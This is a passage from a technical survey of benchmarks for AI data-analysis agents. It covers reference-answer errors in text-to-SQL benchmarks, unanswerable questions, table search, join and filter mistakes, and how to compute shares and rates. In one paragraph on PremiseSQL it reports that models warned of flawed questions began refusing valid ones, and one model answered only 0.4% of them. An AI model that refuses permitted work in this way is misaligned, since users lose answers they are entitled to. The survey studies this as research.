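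The log cannot settle every reference answer, because it records how the data changed but cannot determine what an ambiguous question means. One question allowed tax to be rounded on each receipt or on the total, and the two readings differed by 24 to 35 cents, so the system had to add a rule to the wording. The audit also keeps some tasks that the log does not confirm, labelled "corroborated" or "unverified". As evidence that the references are right, Zhang and colleagues point out that two strong models match them on 90% and 94% of runs, after allowing for differences in format. This evidence again relies on agreement between models, which can mislead, as the Bronze members example shows. The method also works only for simulated companies, because real ones rarely keep a complete record of why their data changed.

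### Errors in published reference answers

Human experts make many mistakes too. The evidence comes from text-to-SQL benchmarks, whose published reference queries others can inspect. The most detailed audit, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026), examined 498 items from BIRD Mini-Dev and all 121 items in the snow version of Spider 2.0 that had public reference queries. BIRD Mini-Dev is a selection from BIRD's development set, the public part that researchers use to test their systems.

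The audit had three stages:

1. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model reviewed each item. It received the question, any background note, the reference query and the schema, and it could run up to 30 rounds of test queries. It then wrote a report on whether the item was correct and whether the question was ambiguous.
2. Two of the authors independently checked every item that the agent had flagged, running queries and consulting outside sources. All four authors discussed any disagreement. They confirmed 228 of the 274 flagged items in BIRD Mini-Dev and 70 of the 79 in Spider 2.0.
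3. The authors searched other items on the same databases for the errors they had already found. For BIRD Mini-Dev, they also included 161 faulty items from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise, most of which their agent had found as well.

The final count was 263 faulty items in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and 76 in Spider 2.0 (62.8%). Jin and colleagues sorted the annotation errors into four types. An item can have more than one type, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

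| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0 (snow) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | 77 | 37 | the question excludes the end points of a range and the query includes them |
| The query misreads the data or schema | 152 | 44 | an event has several budget rows and the query does not add them up |
| The query or note gets outside knowledge wrong | 28 | 9 | the query leaves out racing drivers who finished a lap behind the winner |
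| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | two tables have a diagnosis column and the question does not say which to use |

One BIRD item asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. Its background note equates those grades with "K-12", and the reference query therefore sorts schools by K-12 enrolment. That figure also includes kindergarten, so a school with a large kindergarten could rank first without having the most pupils in grades 1 through 12.

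An agent that trusts the note will make the same mistake and be marked correct, so an error rate of 52.8% does not mean that 52.8% of the marks are wrong. To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 items from BIRD's development set and found that 48 needed correcting. They fixed 41 queries, 19 questions, 17 notes and one schema description. For six items they also changed the data, because a wrong query happened to return the right result. They then ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected versions of the sample.

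On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of an agent's answers from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Twelve agents scored higher and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to fifth, and OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th. GSR's score improved slightly, but it fell from fourth to 13th because most of the others improved more.

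CHESS had lost marks mainly for correct queries. On 12 items where only the reference query had been wrong, 11 of CHESS's original queries matched the corrected reference. In five of the 12, the original annotators had counted rows without removing duplicates. In the clinic database, the same mistake would give 5 inspected clinics instead of 4, because C1 appears twice in `inspections`.

Jin and colleagues summarized the changes with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on the 100 original items correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was fairly representative. The rankings before and after correction correlated at only 0.32, which could easily arise by chance with 16 agents (*p* = 0.23). An agent's rank on the faulty items was therefore a poor guide to its rank on the corrected ones.

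The exact shifts are somewhat uncertain. With 100 items, each answer is worth one percentage point, so a few answers can move an agent several places when scores are close. The annotators also revised each item for up to three rounds to reach agreement with the o3-based reviewer, which could favour agents that interpret the items as o3 does. Neither concern fully accounts for a rise from 62% to 81%.

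Other audits support the broad finding but report different error rates. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues checked 200 random items from BIRD's development set by hand and found errors in 68, or 34%. They cite earlier estimates of about 7% to 50% for the same set, and attribute the spread to different methods and definitions of an error. Jin and colleagues use a strict definition that, for example, counts an item as faulty if its note computes a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, since the result can be a year too high.

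SALUS detects errors by having several models write their own queries and learning which models to trust on which kinds of query. On 298 items checked by hand, it had an F1 score of 0.92, which combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A simple majority vote of four models scored 0.89, so agreement between models is a fairly good way to find suspect references, despite the danger of shared mistakes. SALUS estimates error rates of 37% for BIRD's full development set and 27% for the original Spider's. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues calculate that with this much error, two systems whose BIRD scores differ by 5 points or less cannot be reliably ranked, and the top system on BIRD cannot be told apart from the next 20.

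In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026), Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues examined the apparent failures of a query-writing model on Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, another text-to-SQL benchmark. They used two checks that do not rely on the reference query. One translates a query back into ordinary language and compares it with the question. The other builds a small artificial database and tests whether the query returns what the question calls for. They trace over two-thirds of the apparent failures to faulty labels in the benchmarks. This is a share of failures, not of all items, so it is compatible with the lower error rates above. A model that fails 30 of 100 questions would not necessarily score 90 with correct labels, because faulty references also cause wrong answers to be marked right, as shown by the 8.0 answers that went from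 right to wrong in the audit by Jin and colleagues.

Benchmark builders have tried to fix these errors. The Spider 2.0 team updated its reference queries on October 29, 2025. Jin and colleagues had audited the August 20 version, so their 62.8% figure predates the update. BIRD's team released a corrected development set in November 2025, after a review by five PhD students and industry engineers, but 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou, Colaco and colleagues had found remained.

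Even a correct reference can go out of date. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* attributes most failures in the company's work on the snow version to the benchmark's instability, including live data that had changed, datasets that were no longer available and ambiguous questions. The company has an interest in this diagnosis because it is promoting its own replacement for the benchmark. Benchmarks that use fixed files, such as DAB, avoid changed and missing data.

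### One right answer or many

Ambiguous questions cause errors, so most benchmark builders word theirs precisely. Hex argues that this has gone too far and calls the usual benchmark questions "overspecified pub trivia", because the question writer makes decisions that an analyst would normally have to make. For example, a manager at the health authority might ask, "Is North short of beds?" In the benchmark version, "What share of beds in open clinics is in North?", the question writer has already chosen the measure, excluded the closed clinic and ruled out a comparison with population.

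Hex's DataBench includes open-ended tasks as well as questions with a definite answer. In one open-ended task, an advertising agency cites its own figures to request a 30% increase in spending, and the AI agent has to say whether to approve it. Another asks whether to keep offering two free months on annual plans. Each task has a written guide for the language model that marks the answers. The guide gives the right conclusion, the evidence for it and the likely traps.

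The strongest argument for such tasks is that an agent can get every number right and still give bad advice. Hex asked whether orders shipped in several boxes lead to more support requests. Claude Opus 5 counted correctly, which would have earned full marks on a benchmark that checked only the counts, but it then concluded that each extra box causes more complaints. The data don't establish this, because Shorelane's warehouse splits orders when stock is short or scattered, and those stock problems cause delays and complaints anyway.

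Ma and colleagues accept that people ask open-ended questions, such as "What should I do to improve my support process?", which came from a company they interviewed. They kept to fixed answers in DAB because anyone can then score an agent automatically and get the same result every time, while judging by people or a language model would be harder to scale and repeat. They also see no need for one benchmark to cover everything, since database engineers have long used separate tests for analysis and for recording transactions.

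Much of this disagreement is about vague wording, but a vaguely worded question can still have one right answer. Hex's own question about order volume by channel leaves four decisions unstated, yet it has a correct result because Shorelane's documents and data settle all four. A SynthCorp question about a simulated bank ranks districts by "Net Deposit Inflow" without defining the term. The agent has to find the definition, which excludes loans and interest, in a code book. Builders can therefore make questions less explicit and still mark the answers automatically, as long as the missing information is in the documents or data.

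This method is harder to apply to recommendations, and some evidence suggests that they test a different skill. Models in Hex's tests averaged 75% on questions with definite answers and 66% on open-ended tasks. The smallest models nearly matched the best on the first group but fell far behind on tasks that required more judgment. Hex, which sells data-analysis software, wrote the 100 tasks and keeps them private, so outsiders cannot check whether the marking guides reward the right conclusions. Those guides are also reference answers, and they can contain the kinds of errors the audits found.

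### Questions the data cannot answer

Some questions have no answer in the data. The clinic tables contain no staff data, so an agent asked how many nurses work in North should say that it cannot tell. Most of the benchmarks above leave such questions out, so they do not penalize an agent for always giving a number. ClickHouse's schema check removed these questions, and SynthCorp's three checks are meant to reject them.

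The simplest way to include unanswerable questions is to ask for information that the collection lacks. Siebenmann, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) wrote 199 questions to test *OGD4All*, a system for questioning the city of Zurich's open data. Of these, 169 have an answer, and each comes with a list of the datasets needed and a program that computes the result. The other 30 have no answer in the 430 available datasets. They score whether a system can tell the two groups apart separately from whether its answers are correct, so that it can't make up for invented answers by doing well on the ordinary questions. The strongest model they tested rejected the unanswerable questions almost perfectly, which suggests that a wholly missing dataset is fairly easy to notice.

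Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, made the flaws subtler by starting from valid questions. They took 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD and had GPT-5.1 alter each question, or the schema supplied with it, to introduce one specified flaw. The model could give up if no sensible change was possible. A second model checked the results, and people then reviewed them. The flaws fall into four categories, illustrated here with the clinic database:

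| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expression error | the wording has several possible meanings | "Which clinic is best?" |
| Premise contradiction | the conditions conflict with each other or with the schema | "Which clinics with under 20 beds have over 50?" |
| Missing premise | a necessary condition, table or column is absent | "How many nurses work in North?" |
| Beyond ability | SQL cannot express the request, or it needs outside knowledge | "Which clinic is nearest a railway station?" |

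Lin and colleagues paired each altered question with its original. Without the originals, a system that refused every question would get a perfect score. They tested 16 models in three ways. When asked just to write a query, the models detected 32% of the flaws on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 49%. Detection improved when the instructions warned that the question might contain errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro then detected 71% of the flaws and still wrote queries for 99.5% of the valid questions. When the instructions stated that the question was flawed, most models detected over 90% of the flaws but also began refusing valid questions, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote queries for only 0.4% of them.

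The design relies on the original items being sound. Lin and colleagues took most of their BIRD questions from a filtered version of BIRD, but Zhou, Colaco and colleagues estimate that 27% of items in Spider's development set are faulty, some because the question is ambiguous. A model would be right to object to an ambiguous question, but Lin and colleagues' benchmark would count the objection as a false alarm.

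It is also difficult to be sure that a question has no answer, because the builder has to rule out every route to one rather than find a single route that works. Hex failed to do this with the five "impossible" tasks that Claude Fable 5 solved. Other tasks do lack the information needed to answer them. One concerns whether to merge customer records left over from Shorelane's purchase of a competitor with those of existing customers. Nothing in the data links the two sets of identities, so no merge is safe. Fable 5 noticed this but still recommended merging a hundred of the records.

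## Finding the tables, joining records and filtering them

Before an agent can compute a share or a median, it has to find the right tables, match their rows and drop the rows that don't belong. Mistakes at these steps usually raise no error. In the clinic example, North has 33.3% of the beds in open clinics, but a careless join gives 46.7% and a missing filter gives 25%.

### Finding the tables

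In a small database, an agent can look at everything, as in the clinic run. Choosing a table gets harder when several could hold the figure. A query on the wrong table rarely returns an error, because tables on the same subject tend to have similar columns.

Text-to-SQL benchmarks hardly test whether a system can find the right tables. *Octopus* (2026), which presents a benchmark for finding tables, reports that they include questions that need joins but give the system the right database. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that only selects tables. Its average F1 score on clean BIRD databases was 95.8%, so close to the maximum that such databases can't be used to tell good searchers from poor ones.

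DAB makes the search easier by giving the agent a description of every database. Ma and colleagues attribute only 11% of wrong answers to choosing the wrong data. One agent, for example, looked for a book's language in the `description` column when it was in the `details` column. Even on `stockmarket`, which has 2,754 tables, the agents answered 80% to 84% of questions correctly, and 72% to 92% when the researchers withheld the description and the hints. Most of those tables are probably alike, with one for each stock, so the number of tables is a poor guide to how hard a search is.

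Brown measured how well agents find tables in ClickHouse's rebuilt warehouse, where they get no schema at the start. Of the 201 questions, 83 need the tables from Salesforce, and Brown counted how often each model's queries used those tables at all. Models in the top half of the ranking used them on 87% to 98% of the 83 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 47%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate was 20 percentage points lower on these questions than on the rest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 9 points lower.

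Querying the right part of the warehouse doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only model to query the Salesforce tables on all 83 questions, and its pass rate on them was still 7 points below its rate on the other questions. Brown's measure is also generous, since it counts a query that touches any table in that layer, even the wrong one. The vote that settled the reference answers had probably already removed some of the hardest searches.

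### Searching a data lake

The main task in LakeQA, the collection of Wikipedia pages and US government files, is finding the data. Wang and colleagues report that its roughly 40 million files include more than a million tables. Each of the 1,007 questions needs 13 documents on average, about 11 of them from data.gov. A smaller set of 135 questions is cheaper to run.

Annotators built each question from a chain of smaller ones. They picked a document, turned a fact in it into a small question, and looked for another document that could provide a question that depended on the answer. They then merged the chain into one question and removed any wording that would identify a file. For example, New York's data on violent incidents in schools has "vadir" in its name, so they referred to violent incidents instead.

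The agent has two search tools. One returns datasets whose names begin with a given string. The other passes keywords to the search services of Wikipedia and data.gov and ranks the results by the words they share with the request. Neither searches the rows of the tables. Other tools list a dataset's files, preview a file's columns, download up to five files at a time and run Python on them. The agent makes one call per turn and has limited turns and time.

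The agent also has to check that a file covers the right place and period. According to the instructions, a dataset called `traffic-incidents-2020` could come from Chicago or New York. A file from the wrong city would probably have similar columns and produce a plausible total.

Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on the full set with 32.9%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 18.4% and DeepSeek-R1 with 16.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11.4%, and GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 about 5% each. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 only on the smaller set because of its cost, and it scored 45.9%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

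In the logs, Sonnet's searches returned 42% of the documents it needed, but it opened only 13% of them. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 39% and 6%. The needed documents are easy to overlook because they made up only about one in 70 of those that Sonnet's searches returned.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the runs on the 135 questions by how far each one got:

| Outcome | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
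|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3 | 24 | 45 |
| Searches returned none of the needed datasets | 112 | 31 | 20 |
| Searches returned a needed dataset, but the agent opened no needed file | 10 | 56 | 19 |
| The agent downloaded a needed file and did not use it | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| The agent used a needed file and answered wrongly | 10 | 20 | 49 |

They conclude that finding documents is the main bottleneck and that reasoning over them matters less. The counts clearly support this for the two GPT models. For Sonnet, more than half of the 90 failures came after it had used a needed file. However, that category includes any failed run in which the agent used at least one needed file, even if it missed a dozen others.

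Some correct answers must also have come from runs that skipped steps the annotators intended. If every correct run had opened all its documents, Sonnet would have opened at least 33% of the needed documents on average, but it opened 13%. One published task suggests how this can happen. It filters four years of Washington state school test results down to the city with the state's land-grant university, then asks for enrolment in that city's school district. A model can skip the test results if it has learned in training that Washington State University is in Pullman.

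Accuracy is highest on questions that need up to eight documents and drops steeply beyond about 14. A better search engine may not solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues gave Sonnet a standard ranked text search over samples of 10,000 to 50,000 documents, it scored between 31% and 37%, compared with 33% using the original tools over the whole data lake. They argue that the harder part is working out, after each partial result, what is still missing and what to search for next.

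### Outdated and duplicate tables

In a company's data warehouse, an agent may find tables on the right subject and still pick the wrong copy. Suppose the health authority keeps a table called `clinics_backup`, made before clinic C5 closed. It lists all five clinics as open, so running the correct query from the first section on it would return 40 of 160 beds, or 25%. To avoid this error, the agent has to notice that two tables describe the same clinics and work out which one is current.

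Zhang and colleagues measured how often this choice arises in their simulated companies. In Retail-1000, the largest, the authoritative table has redundant copies on 68% of tasks. The figure is 63% for the logistics company and between 0% and 38% for the other five. The copies include backups, staging tables (where data wait before processing) and replicas for reports. Documents cause a similar problem. On 64% of tasks, a document or glossary entry contains an outdated version of a fact the agent needs.

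An agent that relied on a single keyword search would often miss a table it needed. Zhang and colleagues searched the names, columns and catalog descriptions of Retail-1000's roughly 1,400 tables with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with a request. The top 50 results included every table needed on only 55% of tasks.

Agarwal, Biswal and colleagues (2026) note in *Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* that data lakes often store original tables alongside copies with the missing values filled in. In the clinic database, an analyst might have filled in C5's missing 2025 score with the average of the other clinics, 67.5. East's average score would then be 58.75 in the copy and 50 in the original. The copy suits some purposes, but its columns don't show which scores are estimates and which came from inspections.

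Benchmark builders disagree about whether to include such copies. The table-selection study that found clean BIRD databases too easy also made messy versions of five of them, with redundant views, tables split into pieces and tables with degraded data. *Argo-Bench* (2026) leaves out copies and conflicting figures. The tables and columns in its warehouse come from a demonstration system for Oracle's business software, and an agent has to work out which of the many tables matter. *Argo-Bench* argues that real companies make up for messy data with semantic layers and the knowledge of their staff. A benchmark that supplied a messy warehouse with such a layer would mostly test whether the agent can use the layer.

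The clean design makes failures easier to interpret, because an agent that picks the wrong table has misunderstood how the business organizes its data. But the results are weak evidence of how an agent would perform on a warehouse like Retail-1000, where it could understand the business perfectly and still query a backup table from last year.

### Joining records whose keys differ

Some questions cannot be answered from a single table. To compute beds per resident in North, an agent needs both `clinics` and `districts`. *Octopus* therefore separates questions that need one table from questions that need several. Once the agent has the tables, it has to decide whether two columns refer to the same things and, if they do, how to convert the values in one column to the form used in the other.

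Some mismatches between join keys are easy to notice. In DAB's `bookreview` dataset, the `bid_` and `bref_` prefixes make an exact join return no rows, and an agent that samples both columns can remove the prefixes and match on the numbers.

A partial mismatch is more dangerous. In `usaspending`, DAB's builders randomly replaced characters with look-alikes. Some identifiers still match exactly, so a join returns a normal-looking table with many contracts missing. Suppose the clinic database had the same problem and `inspections` listed C1 as `CI`. An agent using an exact join to find what share of beds in inspected open clinics is in North would keep only C2, C3 and C4, and get 10 of 90 beds, or 11.1%.

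The usual fix is to convert both columns to a common form before comparing them, for instance by changing every letter I to 1, O to 0 and S to 5. `C1` and `CI` then match, but so would two different identifiers such as `A5` and `AS`. Where DAB's values have thousands of different added prefixes, an agent has to work through them row by row.

Agents can easily miss this kind of damage. When Ma and colleagues withheld the hints about data faults, the agents never discovered the altered identifiers in `usaspending`. They also did less work, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 making 39 tool calls per run instead of the 54 it made with hints, and Gemini 3.1 Pro making 23 instead of 49. But the extra work with hints didn't make these two models more accurate. Sonnet answered 34% of the questions correctly with the hints and 40% without them, and Gemini answered 40% and 42%. Only GPT-5.5 did better with the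 hints, at 50% against 38%. Each score comes from 50 runs, so small differences mean little. Still, knowing that the keys are damaged is evidently not enough to repair them.

A warning can also cause errors. One question in DAB's customer-management dataset doesn't involve damaged keys, although others in the dataset do. An agent given the general hint rejected its correct first answer to this question and gave a wrong one. Without the hint, it answered correctly in two of five runs.

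Names are harder to match than codes. One company that Ma and colleagues interviewed matches its customers to its sales records by lowercasing company names and removing endings such as "Inc" and "Corp". This matches "Acme Inc" to "acme", but it doesn't match an abbreviation such as "IBM" to the full name.

Benchmarks can isolate key mismatches in several ways. *TabJoinBench* (2026) tests only the step before joining, finding which tables can be joined, and uses deliberately altered data. DAB mixes its difficulties, but 17 of its 104 questions involve mismatched keys and no facts hidden in text. Ten of the 17 concern films and come from one dataset, `imdb`. On these, Sonnet scored 76%, GPT-5.5 62% and Gemini 38%.

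The film questions also involve long chains of joins. One is about writers who have a pseudonym and worked on films associated with a US company, which requires joining people, their other names, their credits, films and companies. Each of the ten answers is the alphabetically first name, title or similar value. Repeated rows cannot change which value comes first, so these questions test whether an agent keeps the right rows but not whether it counts rows twice.

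### Chains of joins and repeated rows

Each join in a chain can lose rows. If 95% of rows match at each of four joins, and the losses are independent, only about 81% remain (0.95⁴), yet the final table has the right columns and looks complete.

A join can also add rows. Suppose someone asks, "What share of beds in open clinics that have had an inspection is in North?" All four open clinics have had one, so the answer is still 33.3%. An agent might write this query:

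```sql
SELECT SUM(CASE WHEN c.district = 'North' THEN c.beds ELSE 0 END) AS north_beds,
       SUM(c.beds) AS all_beds
FROM clinics c
JOIN inspections i ON c.clinic_id = i.clinic_id
WHERE c.status = 'open';
```

The join key is correct, and so is the filter. But C1 has two inspections, so the join produces two rows for it, each with all 30 beds:

| clinic_id | district | beds | year | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
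| C1 | North | 30 | 2024 | 80 |
| C1 | North | 30 | 2025 | 90 |
| C2 | North | 10 | 2025 | 70 |
| C3 | South | 20 | 2025 | 60 |
| C4 | East | 60 | 2025 | 50 |

The beds now add up to 150, of which 70 are in North, and the query returns 70 of 150, or 46.7%.

If clinic *i* has *b*ᵢ beds and *m*ᵢ matching rows in the other table, the query adds up *m*ᵢ*b*ᵢ instead of *b*ᵢ. If every clinic had two inspections, both sums would double, so the share would still be right but the total number of beds would be double the true number. Shares go wrong when some groups have more matches than others. The mistake is hard to spot in testing because a query can pass on one question and fail on the next.

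The safe repair is to replace the join with the condition `c.clinic_id IN (SELECT clinic_id FROM inspections)`, which checks for an inspection and keeps each clinic to one row. Using `SUM(DISTINCT c.beds)` instead is unsafe because it adds each different number of beds only once. It gives the right answer here only because the four clinics have different numbers of beds. If C2 also had 30 beds, North would have 60, but the query would return 30.

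A real case combines this problem with missing business knowledge. *Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026) describes a test of an agent on 107 questions that colleagues had asked about their company's sales, marketing and customer data. One question was how much of the sales pipeline, meaning the value of possible deals, a conference had influenced. The agent had the definitions of all the tables it needed, covering registrations, attendance, customer accounts and deals, but its query, though tidy, returned 4.4 times the correct figure.

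The company's marketing staff apply three rules to this question:

1. An account counts once, even if it sent several people.
2. Deals that already existed before the conference don't count.
3. Signing up is not enough, so a person who never went doesn't count.

The agent broke all three rules, none of which appears in the tables. Breaking the first causes the same error as the double-counted clinic. An account with one $50,000 deal and four people on the list would add $200,000 to the total. No company would want that total, so a careful agent could avoid the error by checking for deals that appear more than once.

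The other two rules are choices. Another company might reasonably credit a conference with speeding up deals that were already under way. An agent can't derive such choices from the data, so it has to find them in a document or in earlier queries, or ask.

Sikaria reports that 61 of the 107 questions need a join. Given only the table definitions, the agent answered 11% of these correctly and 32% of all 107, which implies about 59% on the questions that need no join. Joins are probably not the only cause of the gap between 11% and 59%, because questions that span several tables are also likely to depend on more unwritten rules. With the best added context, the agent answered 82% of the join questions correctly, which indicates that it could write the joins once it had the company's rules.

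### Filtering by status, date and missing values

To filter records, the agent has to turn a phrase such as "open clinics" into exact conditions, using column names and sample values. If it leaves out the status condition in the clinic example, it gets 40 of 160 beds, or 25%.

The outdated backup gave the same answer. A checker that compares only final answers would mark both runs wrong, and someone would have to read the queries to see that one agent chose a bad table and the other forgot a filter. The simulated companies offer a cleaner test, because Zhang and colleagues made sure that leaving out any one condition of a composite question changes the answer.

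Agents also add or drop conditions without reason. Ma and colleagues describe two examples in which the queries ran normally. In one, the agent fetched only 200 reviews and 500 books, although the question set no limit, and computed its answer from that sample. In the other, the question asked for books with a perfect average rating of 5.0, but the agent's final steps never applied that condition.

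Dates are harder to handle because the order of the steps matters. Suppose the question is which clinics scored below 85 at their latest inspection. Clinic C1 scored 80 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so it should not be on the list. An agent that first keeps the scores below 85 and then picks each clinic's latest remaining row will include C1, because the first step removed its 2025 score. The agent should find each clinic's latest inspection first and then filter by score.

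Several questions in DAB's `civic_unstructured` dataset have this structure, such as those asking for projects whose most recent report before a given date has the status "not started". The three agents scored between 20% and 34% on the dataset, but its questions also depend on damaged keys and facts hidden in text.

DAB's customer-management questions specify today's date, because answers that depend on relative dates would otherwise change from day to day. One question asks which states closed cases fastest in the past six quarters and sets the date at October 26, 2022. "The past six quarters" could still mean the six complete calendar quarters from April 2021 to September 2022, or the 18 months up to October 26. The agent has to choose, and a query for either period would run.

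A SQL filter can drop rows with missing values because it keeps only rows for which its condition is true, and comparing a missing value with anything gives neither true nor false. Suppose the status of C2 is blank. The condition `status <> 'closed'` then drops C2 along with C5, even though C2 isn't marked closed, and North's share becomes 30 of 110 beds, or 27.3%. C2 should count if it is open, but the table doesn't record that.

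A column can also be mostly empty while another holds the same information. Agarwal and colleagues describe a `purchase` table whose `brand` column is only partly filled in, but whose `name` column reliably starts with the brand, as in "Nike Air Max". An agent asked for the rolling average of Nike sales writes the obvious filter, `brand = 'Nike'`, and silently leaves out every Nike product with an empty brand. The correct query uses `name LIKE 'Nike %'`, which matches names that begin with "Nike" and a space.

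The agent can see both columns and may even know that both contain brands, but it doesn't know that one of them is unreliable. It could find this out by counting the empty values. The better filter also has a weakness, because it relies on every name starting with the brand. A listing called "Polo shirt" would count as a Polo product even if another company made it.

### Conditions buried in free text

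Sometimes no column holds the value to filter on. In the version of the clinic database where the district appears only in a note, the agent has to extract it from each note before filtering. Agents in DAB nearly always do this with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. For example, `\d{4}` matches any four digits in a row.

Patterns work well when the text is regular. One of the companies interviewed for DAB planned to use them to find software versions such as "v2.1.3" in its support tickets. Patterns work badly on DAB's `patents` dataset, where dates appear in many forms, including "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". A pattern for a month, a day, a comma and a year matches "March 18, 2019" but neither of these. Adding a pattern for each missed form helps only with the forms the agent has seen.

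Patents with an unrecognised date end up with an empty one, so a filter for patents granted in the second half of 2019 drops them along with those granted outside that period. The effect on the answer is easy to miss. Ma and colleagues found that none of the patterns the agents wrote covered all the date formats. In the main runs, no agent answered any of the three `patents` questions correctly in five attempts each. The date formats may not be the only reason, because the questions also involve moving averages and the levels of a patent classification.

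In `pancancer_atlas`, a collection of cancer patients' records, an agent searched the text for "MALE" to find male patients and labelled women as men, because "FEMALE" contains "MALE". One of the three questions in this dataset concerns only female breast cancer patients, and this mistake could exclude all of them. The pattern `\bMALE\b` avoids the problem by matching "MALE" only as a separate word. In `bookreview`, a pattern meant to find a book's year of publication similarly matched part of its ISBN, the number that identifies an edition. For example, an ISBN that starts with 9781984 contains "1984".

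An agent can catch the first kind of error by counting the rows in which its pattern found nothing, because many patents without dates are a clear warning. This check would have missed the second kind, since every patient's record contained a match. To catch that error, the agent would have to read some records and compare them with the labels it had assigned.

An agent could also have a language model read each text. This is the only option when the condition depends on meaning, as in DAB's `agnews` dataset, where an agent has to decide whether a news article is about sport or business. Ma and colleagues saw only Claude Sonnet 4.6 use a language model this way, and only on `agnews`. It scored 45% on that dataset, compared with 40% for GPT-5.5 and 25% for Gemini. Reading is expensive. The `cve` dataset contains 95 megabytes of text about software vulnerabilities, and agents pulled its records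 into their own context to clean and match them. Sonnet spent $269 on `cve`, more than a third of its total for all 17 datasets, and answered 8% of the questions correctly. Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents ready-made extraction tools, such as date parsers, so that they don't have to write a new pattern for every question.

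## Computing shares, medians and weighted composite scores

Once an agent has the right rows, it still has to calculate a figure from them. The arithmetic is rarely hard, because the database or a Python program does it, but the names of statistics often don't fully specify the calculation. "Median" has three common definitions when the number of values is even, and a composite score requires at least six decisions. If the agent's choices differ from the question writer's, its answer is wrong, and no error message appears.

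Questions that need such calculations are common. Li and colleagues classed 24.5% of BIRD's questions as involving numeric computing, and about a third of DAB's 104 questions require calculating a share, rate or average.

### Shares and rates

A share is a part divided by a whole, and most of the ambiguity lies in the whole. The clinic database gives four different answers to questions that sound alike:

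| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of beds in open clinics is in North? | 40 ÷ 120 | 33.3% |
| What share of all beds is in North? | 40 ÷ 160 | 25% |
| What share of open clinics is in North? | 2 ÷ 4 | 50% |
| What share of North's beds is in open clinics? | 40 ÷ 40 | 100% |

A manager who asks "How much of our capacity is in North?" could mean 33.3%, 25% or 50%. An answer of 100% comes from dividing within North instead of across the districts, an easy mistake when a query groups by the wrong column. The same mistake is possible on a DAB question that asks which types of breast tumour have the highest percentage of mutations in the CDH1 gene among living patients. The natural reading is to divide the mutated cases of each type by all patients with that type. If one type has 10 mutations among 1,000 patients and another has 5 among 10, the rarer type ranks first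 with 50% against 1%, although the common type accounts for two-thirds of the mutations.

Shares can be extreme when the total is small. An agency whose only contract is worth $2 million has 100% of its contracts above $1 million, so DAB's question about which US agency has the highest proportion of such contracts covers only agencies with at least 10 contracts. Ratios can also need detailed wording. Another DAB question compares the funding granted to capital projects and disaster projects between two dates. The question writers specify which total is the numerator, how many decimals to give, and that each project counts under the type it had when it received the money, because types change.

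In PostgreSQL and SQLite, dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction, so `40 / 120` returns 0, while DuckDB returns 0.333. The error can be harder to notice in a rate than in a share that comes out as 0. East has 60 open beds for 50,000 people, and computing its beds per 1,000 people as `60 * 1000 / 50000` returns 1 instead of 1.2. Writing `1000.0` instead of `1000` keeps the decimals.

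Rates add a further choice when someone wants an average. These are the open beds per 1,000 people:

| District | Open beds | Population | Beds per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 40,000 | 1.0 |
| South | 20 | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| East | 60 | 50,000 | 1.2 |
| All districts | 120 | 100,000 | 1.2 |

The overall rate is 1.2, but the mean of the three district rates is (1.0 + 2.0 + 1.2) ÷ 3 = 1.4. If district *i* has *a*ᵢ beds and *b*ᵢ thousand people, and there are *n* districts, the two calculations are

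ratio of totals = Σ*a*ᵢ / Σ*b*ᵢ

mean of ratios = (1/*n*) Σ(*a*ᵢ / *b*ᵢ)

The ratio of totals is also a mean of the district rates, weighted by population. South has a tenth of the people but gets a third of the weight in the plain mean, so its high rate pulls that figure up. The ratio of totals, 1.2, describes provision for the whole population, and the plain mean, 1.4, describes the average district. Both are valid answers to "What is the average number of beds per 1,000 people?" Rewording the question as "Across all three districts together, how many beds in open clinics are there per 1,000 residents?" removes the ambiguity.

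Ma and colleagues give averaging averages as an example of a faulty plan. For a DAB question about which decade's books have the highest average rating, an agent averaged each book's reviews, then averaged those book averages within each decade. The intended calculation averages the decade's reviews directly. If one book has 99 reviews averaging 4.0 and another has a single review of 5, the agent's method gives 4.5 and the intended one gives 4.01. The phrase "highest average rating" fits either method, so the agent's reading was defensible. Still, all three agents answered 93% of the runs on that dataset correctly, so they usually found the intended reading.

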